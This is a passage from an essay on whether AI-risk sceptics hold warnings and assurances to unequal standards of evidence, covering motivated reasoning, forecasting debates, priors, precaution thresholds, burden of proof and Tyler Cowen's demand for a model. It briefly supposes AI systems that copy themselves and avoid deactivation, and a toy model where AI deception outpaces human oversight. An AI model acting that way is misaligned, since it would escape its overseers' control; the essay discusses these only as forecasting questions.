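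*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains why the usual experiments can't separate the effect of people's politics from the effect of their prior beliefs. Researchers typically keep a study's method the same and decide at random whether its result will suit the reader's politics. Random assignment normally lets researchers identify what caused a difference, but here a result that suits readers' politics also tends to fit what they already believe. If they rate the study more highly, either could be the reason.

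The saliva test has a similar weakness. Most people who feel well expect a clean result, so news of a dangerous deficiency is surprising as well as unwelcome. To isolate the motive, an experimenter would have to change what people want to be true without changing what they expect. Paying randomly chosen people if a claim turns out to be correct might do this, but experimenters can't arrange that for newspaper columnists.

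MacCoun (1998) reviewed research on bias in the interpretation of scientific evidence, including the accusations that scientists make against each other. He distinguished three ways of judging evidence that can look the same from outside. "Hot" bias comes from wanting a particular conclusion, and "cold" bias comes from ordinary errors of thinking. In what he called skeptical processing, someone reads the evidence fairly but reaches a different verdict because they have a different prior or think one kind of mistake would be worse than the other.

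### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The closest evidence on AI risk comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project that put 11 sceptics in contact with 11 people it called "concerned" over April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

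The participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and held video calls with members of the other group, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

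| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

Even the small shift on the concerned side had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the public and political response to AI that spring, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4.

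Misunderstanding between the groups doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. At the end, each group summarized the other's best arguments, mostly in terms the other would have accepted. But Alex Lawsen, who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

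Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass human abilities in every relevant field, and Rosenberg and colleagues consider this disagreement one of the main reasons for the gap. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

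### Which claim is extraordinary?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than they are, given that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

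A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described how this affected the estimates. The sceptics listed the things that must happen for humanity to die out, multiplied their probabilities, and got a small number. Teshi's side did the same for humanity's survival and also got a small number. Each group distrusted the other's forecast because it seemed to require many things to happen.

Ted Sanders, another commenter, thought the burden of proof fell on the concerned group because no technology has ever been able to kill everyone. The group is predicting a break with history and needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the record. He thought this could explain why the group relied on long theoretical arguments, even if its members had no special liking for them. David Mathers agreed with the explanation but didn't think it helped the group much, since long arguments about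 the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute summary, Mathers also asked whether the concerned participants trust arguments with many steps on most subjects or only on AI, which an accuser would need to establish. If only on AI, he thought, they might be guilty of special pleading. One could also ask whether the sceptics dismiss long theoretical arguments on other subjects, such as trade policy. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to study this. Their project covered only AI, so it has no comparison case for either group.

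Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as one possible reason why so much argument changed views so little, but they didn't test for it. Mathers suspected that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters could just as easily be protecting their reputation for calm judgement.

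In the AI debate, it isn't obvious which conclusion is unwelcome. Lord and colleagues knew what their students favoured because they had asked them. With AI, almost everybody would prefer the warnings to be false, including the people who give them. The sceptics weren't optimistic about other harms, though they should have been if they were simply avoiding bad news. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within a thousand years, against 40% for the concerned group. They put the chance that people would misuse AI and cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100 at 4%, twice the concerned group's figure. These estimates count against the idea that sceptics simply avoid bad news, but they don't rule out wishful thinking, because distant or partial disasters may be easier to accept than extinction within a lifetime.

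Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Other recent work also finds differences in belief without establishing motives. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and traces most of the disagreement to different views of cause and effect rather than to moral conflict. It makes no claim about why the speakers argued as they did, since the reasons people give in public need not be the ones that convinced them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the arguments.

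### From the average to one person

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts AI risk sceptics into types, including members of sceptics' organisations whose profession inclines them to question everything, and suggests that people who doubt the theory of evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk. Even if that were true of the group, it would be weak evidence about why any particular sceptic holds the view, since that person may have read the arguments and found them weak.

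The experiments make it reasonable to wonder whether a critic's wishes have affected her standard of evidence, but they are weak evidence against any particular critic, because the average bias is modest and some of it may come from prior beliefs rather than wishes. The accuser is subject to the same bias. He has to decide whether the two claims she judged are alike, and he will probably find the comparison more convincing if he already dislikes her conclusion.

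An accuser would learn more if the critic had said in advance how particular evidence would change her view. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did this. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If METR reported such a result and one of these sceptics then decided that METR's tests had always been poor, the accuser would have evidence that this sceptic examined unwelcome claims more harshly. He would still have to check whether the sceptic had found a real fault in the tests.

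## When unequal standards of evidence are justified

The columnist can admit that she asks for an experiment only from the people forecasting disaster and still reject the charge, if she argues that their forecast and her confidence in engineers should be held to different standards. She might say that the forecast was much less likely to begin with, or that the people making it have the burden of proof. She might also appeal to the consequences of being wrong, though that argument usually helps her opponents.

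### Starting odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 999 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds, while a claim that starts at 1 to 9 needs a ratio of 9. Evidence with a ratio of 9 would raise the first claim's probability from 0.1% to only 0.9%.

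So two people can both follow the rule of believing a claim once it is more likely than not, and one can ask for evidence 111 times as strong as the other does without being inconsistent. One person can also ask for very different amounts of evidence for two claims, which is the situation the charge is about.

The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would raise their probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if METR found that AI could survive on its own outside the laboratory. Someone who moves that far is treating the finding as about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A concerned participant who started at 25% and gave the finding the same weight would end up at 77%, so the two would still disagree about whether a catastrophe was likely.

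Someone who starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe already thinks humanity has a 99.9% chance of avoiding it, so she can seem to accept an assurance on no evidence at all. That may be consistent, but it doesn't fully justify the columnist's position. A low prior for catastrophe is no particular reason to trust engineers, since the dangers might never arise in the first place.

### Arguing up and arguing down

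Ben Garfinkel observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people start from very different priors about AI risk. Those who are very worried sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. They seem to assume that the probability starts near 50% and that evidence has to bring it down. Garfinkel often starts from a low probability and feels that someone has to persuade him to raise it.

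Garfinkel thinks this matters most for risks that are hard to analyse. People studying climate change have models with some record of success, and evidence of how earlier changes in temperature affected living things. For misaligned AI, he thought they had mostly loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of current systems, which may be very unlike later ones. Such evidence can't change anyone's initial estimate of the risk very much. Suppose someone hears of several new dangers and gives each a 10% chance of being real. If she could investigate them all fully, she would stop worrying about roughly nine in ten. In practice she can only resolve the ones that are easy to analyse, and she remains worried about the rest. Garfinkel suspects that this explains much of the concern about AI, but he doesn't think it makes the concern irrational, because nobody has ruled the danger out.

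An argument about priors followed *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post by the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026). Chappell wrote that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that nobody could be confident that humanity would survive it for long. A commenter, fergusq, replied that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any one decade, out of all possible decades, is far below 1%. The commenter added that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that there was little or none.

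Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress in AI and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. This seems a better way to choose a prior, since an even spread over all decades would give the 2020s the same probability as the 1340s. But fergusq gave a good historical example to show that early excitement can mean little. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and a general-purpose electronic computer took another century. Chappell answered that people in the 1840s should have thought rapid progress more likely than in an ordinary decade, even if they also thought it was 99% likely that progress would stall.

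David Mathers, who had also commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, disputed the word "extraordinary". He pointed out that superintelligence would break no known law of physics and that companies were about to spend trillions of dollars on AI. As an illustration, he used a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, though he thought it might be much too high. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. He would still worry if the chance for the next decade were a fifth of that.

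All of this happened in January 2026. By October, on Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Someone with fergusq's prior should count that as evidence that superintelligence may be closer. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely they had thought such results were if superintelligence was still far away. If they had thought them very unlikely, they should now change their mind a good deal.

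### Choosing the comparison group

People often try to settle a prior by counting similar cases, but the result can depend entirely on which cases they count. Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that AI's effects are too uncertain to justify holding it back. If AI is another major invention, the base rate for extinction is about 0%, because none of a hundred such inventions has wiped out humanity. If it is a more intelligent successor to humans, the base rate is about 100%, because by Alexander's count about a dozen earlier successor species wiped out their predecessors. LessWrong users call arguing over which comparison to use "reference class tennis".

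In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated the prior for AI causing human extinction by 2070 from dozens of comparisons, including invasive species, product recalls and earlier inventions. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the comparisons. To reach even odds, someone starting at the low end needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,999, compared with 5 for someone starting at the high end.

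That range is huge, but it excludes zero, partly because a run of harmless cases can't show that harm is impossible. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule under which *n* harmless inventions and no fatal ones imply a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next one. Alexander's hundred inventions would therefore give a prior of about 0.5%, five times the median sceptic's estimate. The rule assumes that AI is no more dangerous than the other inventions. Its answer also depends heavily on what is assumed about the risk before any cases are counted, because nobody has observed a human extinction.

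Freitas-Groff thinks reference class tennis is less hopeless than it sounds, because some comparisons are more plausible than others and people can see which ones their conclusion depends on. Knowing which comparison a sceptic relies on also makes it possible to check for a double standard. A columnist who dismisses the risk that AI will cause extinction because no invention has ever done so should be equally sceptical of a promise that AI will end all disease, since no invention has done that either.

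### What a precaution has to save

Even two people with the same probability may need to act differently if they face different costs. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the expected loss that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the total is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is worthwhile when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

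*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*eL*)

| Loss (*L*) | Share removed (*e*) | Cost (*C*) | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05% |

The numbers are only illustrations. In the first row, someone should take the precaution even if the catastrophe is only 2% likely, and she can justify skipping it only if she is more than 99% confident that the catastrophe won't happen. She can consistently act on a fairly weak warning and refuse to rely on a fairly strong assurance, because both follow from the same 1% threshold. In the second row, the precaution costs 50 times as much, so the threshold rises to 50%, and taking the precaution requires as much confidence as skipping it.

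People who demand strong proof from AI developers but act on weaker evidence of danger can defend themselves in this way, though the defence covers only their actions. A 2% chance of catastrophe may justify a cheap safety test, but it doesn't justify telling people that a catastrophe is probably coming. Chappell similarly stressed the difference between saying that superintelligence will arrive and saying that it has a credible chance of arriving.

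The 1% probability is still not enough to support Chappell's argument. It is the chance of building a technology that humanity might not survive, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If one in ten such technologies led to disaster, *p* would be 0.1%, which is too low to justify the precaution in the first row. A much larger *L* would justify it again. Chappell could reasonably say that human extinction is a large enough loss, but his argument would then depend on the size of the loss and not on the 1%.

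The value of *e* can matter just as much. fergusq argued that AI safety research would be a poor use of money even if superintelligence had a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. This amounts to saying that *e* is close to zero. A precaution that costs 1 and removes only a thousandth of a loss of 1,000 can't be worthwhile, however probable the loss. Someone who holds this view may seem to be ignoring evidence of danger when they actually doubt the remedy.

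### Polio vaccine for a child or a monkey

Philosophers debated whether stakes should affect what people accept long before anyone applied the question to AI. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this depends on how bad a mistake would be, so he would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form.

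In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If a scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that it is safe, she will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey thought she should instead give both the same probability that it is safe and let each decide what to do. The stakes then affect the decision to inoculate, but not the probability that the vaccine is safe.

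Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right, and so has already decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replied that she shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, for the same reasons, but he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against his own view. He also conceded that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability. Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's reasoning, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*.

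Jeffrey's separation of belief from action is the more useful idea for judging the charge, even if real scientists can't follow it perfectly. By that standard, a person who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe but supports inexpensive precautions is not being inconsistent. Someone who says the stakes are too high to doubt the warnings is wrongly letting the size of a possible loss raise their estimate of its probability. A sceptic who concludes that nobody should act because nobody has proved the danger is wrongly ignoring the stakes.

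### Who has to supply the evidence

fergusq appealed directly to the rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it. But warnings and assurances are both claims, and each group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had put the burden on the other. The rule is easier on a sceptic who offers no assurance of her own. Alexander describes doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who found no study of whether the virus spread between people and told the public to relax. They treated human-to-human spread as the claim that needed evidence, and acted as though the lack of a study made it unlikely.

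Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that unequal burdens are much rarer than people think, at least when the aim is to find the truth. In that kind of inquiry, everybody should have reasons for what they say. A new theory can seem to face a heavier burden, but often only because supporters of the old one have already gathered their evidence. Courts are an exception because they care more about not convicting an innocent person than about getting every verdict right. Safety is another exception. A householder who offers a handyman a ladder should show that it is sound, because the handyman is the one who could fall. This duty comes from the danger, so it doesn't depend on who spoke first.

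Under the ladder rule, companies that expose the public to a risky AI system should supply the evidence that it is safe. But the reasoning Dare and Kingsbury give for criminal courts, where a heavy burden of proof protects people's liberty, can support putting the burden on whoever wants to ban the system. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum essay, asks how much individual liberty people should give up to reduce AI risk, and argues that they should dismiss long-range forecasts that deserve little confidence. So in a dispute over a pause in AI development, the developers can correctly say that their opponents want to restrict them, and their opponents can correctly say that the developers are putting everyone in danger. The size of the restriction seems a better guide than either rule. A duty to publish test results restricts liberty much less than a ban, so it should need much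 less evidence.

Who holds the evidence also matters. According to *Understanding Evidence* (2018), an American law textbook, courts allocate the burden of proof based on policy, probabilities and which party possesses the evidence. Dare and Kingsbury note that taxpayers have to prove their income because they keep the records, but a used-car buyer has to look for faults himself, even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to hide them. AI developers resemble both the taxpayer and the seller, so lawmakers have reason to ask for their records and also to let outsiders inspect their systems.

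Some of the confusion arises because "burden of proof" can mean either a duty to have evidence or a duty to present it. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) draw this distinction in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct normally needn't present evidence, while someone who denies it should explain why, but both need good grounds for what they believe. Likewise, a sceptic about AI risk may be entitled to let those warning of it present their evidence first, but she still needs grounds of her own to be confident.

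None of these rules specifies how much evidence is enough. In the comments on *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, one commenter wrote that whoever chooses the baseline and assigns the burden of proof has the real power in the argument. The commenter thought that people warning of an AI catastrophe did bear the burden, but only a light one.

### Small probabilities and convenient numbers

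If potential losses have no upper limit, the precaution rule seems to justify almost anything. With a loss of one trillion, a precaution that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile at a probability of one in 100 billion. Philosophers call this kind of demand Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an enormous harm that is almost certainly imaginary. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes faith worthwhile. Jeffrey found the same pattern in Socrates' defence of inquiry. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, people should look even if their chance of finding it is about 0.1%.

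Most warnings about AI don't depend on probabilities that small. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in. Freitas-Groff denies that AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging, since even his lowest prior is 1 in 10,000. The objection applies to someone who says that a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough to justify precaution. At that scale, the precaution carries tiny risks of its own, such as delaying a technology that people will need to survive some other disaster, and nobody can say which risk is larger.

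Ignoring probability altogether is worse. Jeffrey calls the minimax rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, a counsel of extreme pessimism. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and a precaution would reduce that loss by a tenth, someone following minimax would pay up to 100 for the precaution, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million and the expected saving were 0.0001. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise but thought nobody had explained when.

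Precautions can also harm people, and *C* should include those harms. Dare and Kingsbury discuss the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983. Most doctors blamed acid, and they demanded much stronger evidence for the new theory than for their own. A careful trial supported antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend them as the standard treatment until 1994, and the delay harmed patients. Doctors could reasonably have been slow to change their prescriptions, because the existing drugs were safe and healed about 95% of ulcers within weeks, while the early antibiotics had unpleasant side effects. But this didn't justify dismissing the research. Doctors who did so made the same mistake of letting a decision about how to act settle a question about what to believe.

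The hardest problem is that nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI, so a person accused of a double standard can pick a prior, a loss and a cost that justify both her standards, perhaps without noticing. But once she has stated the numbers, other people can apply them to her other views. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and calls that too low to spend money on, but supports spending the same amount to protect humanity from asteroids. Freitas-Groff's highest figure for any known extinction risk he considers is 0.056% over 50 years. If both disasters would be equally bad and the two figures cover the same period, she is consistent only if the money would remove at most 56% as large a share of the AI risk as of the asteroid risk. She might well believe that, since astronomers can see an asteroid coming, or she might answer that asteroid programmes also protect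 cities from smaller strikes, and her critics can check either claim.

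## Demands that warnings come with a mathematical model, a grounded probability or a market bet

People who warn about AI give critics something to check when they state their priors and the losses and costs they assume. Several well-known sceptics want more than that. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked for a mathematical model, and more recently for predictions that investors could use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on any probability of catastrophe that has no method behind it.

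### A model of how the world ends

In May 2023, Cowen discussed AI with Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. According to the programme summary reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state power over a risk that was far from certain. He said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes his reasons. He said that people who worry about COVID or climate change can point to models, and that even someone who dislikes those models can examine their assumptions and test them against data. As far as he could tell, 20 years of serious discussion of AI catastrophe hadn't produced such a model.

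Joe Brenton opened a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, about the challenge. It would resolve to yes only if Cowen publicly acknowledged by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed such a model. This made Cowen the judge of his own challenge, and the passages in the post don't specify what would satisfy him.

One commenter built a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The commenter thought the model too simple to be strong evidence, sent it to Cowen, and reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems fair, because anyone can write equations that predict a catastrophe, and they support a warning only if there is independent reason to believe their assumptions.

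Another commenter pointed to an existing model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It multiplies the probabilities of six steps to catastrophe, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If every step has a probability of 60%, the result is 4.7%. At 90% it is 53%. The result depends almost entirely on the probabilities people put in, which are judgements. The commenter doubted that Cowen would like the model, and also thought a single chain of steps was a poor fit for AI risk.

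*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a more elaborate structured model, and in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Brenton suggested that it might move the market towards yes. Samuel Dylan Martin defended the paper in a reply. He thought a fair version of Cowen's demand would require explicit models only for technical questions, such as when AI of a certain ability will arrive. Political questions need other methods. People run wargames and ask experts to judge the chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Physicists can model nuclear fission, but nobody has a mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb. The COVID models, Cowen's example, combined standard equations for the spread of infection with assumptions about public behaviour, and Martin noted that much of the behavioural science turned out to be wrong.

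Martin's defence is effective against a demand that the whole argument be mathematical. It is less helpful on whether a very capable AI would turn against people, because that question isn't purely technical and experts can't draw on a history of such systems the way they can with wars.

### Sloths and compilers

In a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge*, a reader imagined someone 10 million years ago asking for a model of the threat that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone who saw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about chimpanzees' descendants inventing weapons.

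The example shows that a real danger can exist without a testable model of it. But the commenter chose it in hindsight. Someone in the same position could have told thousands of speculative stories about other animals, nearly all of them false, and the sloths would have had no way to pick the right one. So the lack of a model hardly justifies feeling safe, though it does justify being unsure which stories to believe.

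Another commenter on the LessWrong copy proposed a narrower model of how quickly an AI could improve itself. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. An optimizing compiler, which turns code into a more efficient program, can also be used on itself, but the gains soon run out. These two kinds of self-improvement differ in how much each improvement helps with the next.

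A simple equation shows how much this matters. Let *A* be an AI's ability, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*k*

where *c* sets the overall speed and *k* is how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If *A* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.5 per year, then ability after ten years is about 12 when *k* is 0.5, and about 148 when *k* is 1. When *k* is 1.5, *A* becomes infinite after four years, which really means that the equation stops applying and something else, such as a shortage of chips, sets the limit.

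The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of this question and suggested comparing it with data on how AI has improved as developers spent more on it. One check was whether the model wrongly implied that a self-improving AI would have killed everyone in 1982. Such a model is close to what Cowen asked for, because readers could see its assumptions and test them against the data. However, nobody could infer from the value of *k* whether the AI would harm anybody.

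Others have offered models. *Modeling p(doom) with TrojanGDP* responds to the podcast, and *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner described in Faster, Please!, sets out scenarios of extinction and economic growth. The complaint that nobody has produced a single model is therefore out of date, but the request for one tested against data is much harder to meet.

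In *Patrick Collison has a Few Questions for Tyler*, a live Conversations with Tyler interview at Stripe, Cowen said that economists still can't predict crashes or great recessions, and that the best theories often imply that such events are intrinsically hard to predict. He credits those theories with progress anyway. This suggests that he can't reasonably require a model of AI catastrophe to predict when one will happen, though asking for a model at all isn't a double standard, since economists do have models.

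Cowen's view of war is a better comparison. In the transcript of The Portal's podcast episode *The Revolution Will Not Be Marginalized*, he discusses Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined. He worried that falling deaths in war fit two explanations equally well. Wars might keep getting less deadly, or more destructive weapons might make wars rarer until a terrible one arrives. He took the second possibility seriously because of a verbal argument, though he acknowledged that the data couldn't separate it from the first. People who warn about AI are often in the same position. Cowen could answer that wars have happened before, and that he was raising a possibility rather than asking for new government powers. He also said on EconTalk that he didn't think any idea should be dismissed. The charge therefore holds only if he treats the lack of a model as a reason to set AI risk aside.

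### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

Earlier in 2023, Cowen had given a different reason for setting aside the risk of extinction. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023), he argued that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely," he wrote, and he considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine. He also thought that talking about extinction makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe everything being destroyed than to describe how a whole society would work.

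He still favoured work on preventing misalignment and had funded some of it. He also anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option, because Americans' long period of stability is ending whatever they do about AI. If they hold back, they may get the upheaval without the benefits, and China may build the technology instead.

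Scott Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it'll be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, trade for uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. Someone could list a hundred such possibilities, including killing all humans, and conclude that the risk of extinction is 1%. Thinking of another hundred would lower the estimate to 0.5%.

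It is a mistake to treat the listed scenarios as equally likely and equally specific. It also matters how many of them end the same way. If there are 100 mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 1% chance, and 30 of them end in extinction, the risk of extinction is 30% even though every scenario is unlikely. So even if Cowen is right that every specific scenario is improbable, it doesn't follow that extinction is improbable.

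Alexander's summary is somewhat unfair to Cowen, who expected a great deal of disruption and argued for going ahead partly because he saw no stable alternative. That argument about what to do could be right even if the risk were 33%, Alexander's own estimate, although a pause might then look better than Cowen allows. But Cowen never says how large he thinks the risk is, and Alexander has good reason to complain that "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

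Alexander's alternative has the same fault he found in counting scenarios, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. He holds that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, using the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" But suppose we know only that a bloxor must be red, green or blue. Giving each color 50% would add up to 150%, so ignorance alone doesn't supply a number. His 33% comes from having thought about the question a lot, as he says, rather than from any rule about ignorance.

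Cowen's argument also conflicts with his request for a model. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can build a reliable model of them, so the lack of a model isn't evidence that AI is safe. One commenter on the forum post accepted this and said any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge".

The charge against Cowen is strongest when applied to his own forecasts. In the essay that recommends agnosticism, he also writes that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. By 2026 he was making more specific predictions. He expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to 2.5% because of human bottlenecks, according to the video description quoted in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he told a conference in New York, "AI will not bring mass unemployment." He answered "Not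 much" in The Free Press when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

He could defend these forecasts by pointing out that earlier inventions raised living standards without putting most people out of work for good. That is a reasonable argument, but it uses history as a guide to AI, so it isn't agnostic. If he uses a favourable comparison, he should explain why it is better than the worriers' comparisons. He and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement, which the Cato Institute discussed on its podcast, saying that AI *may* become radically more powerful within ten years. He would have been more consistent if he had stuck to claims like that.

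### Probabilities without a method

Alexander wanted Cowen to state a number, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think the numbers make matters worse. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a number that nobody can justify to the people who lose out, such as developers who would have to stop releasing their models openly. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise, or to companies using such forecasts.

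Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but they argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can work out how often a very large asteroid should hit Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments respond to it. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

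They illustrate the result with a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two people who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she can overstate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times over. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two give different answers on only 1% of questions, and even on those their average log scores barely differ. Luck affects the scores much more, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate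 that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

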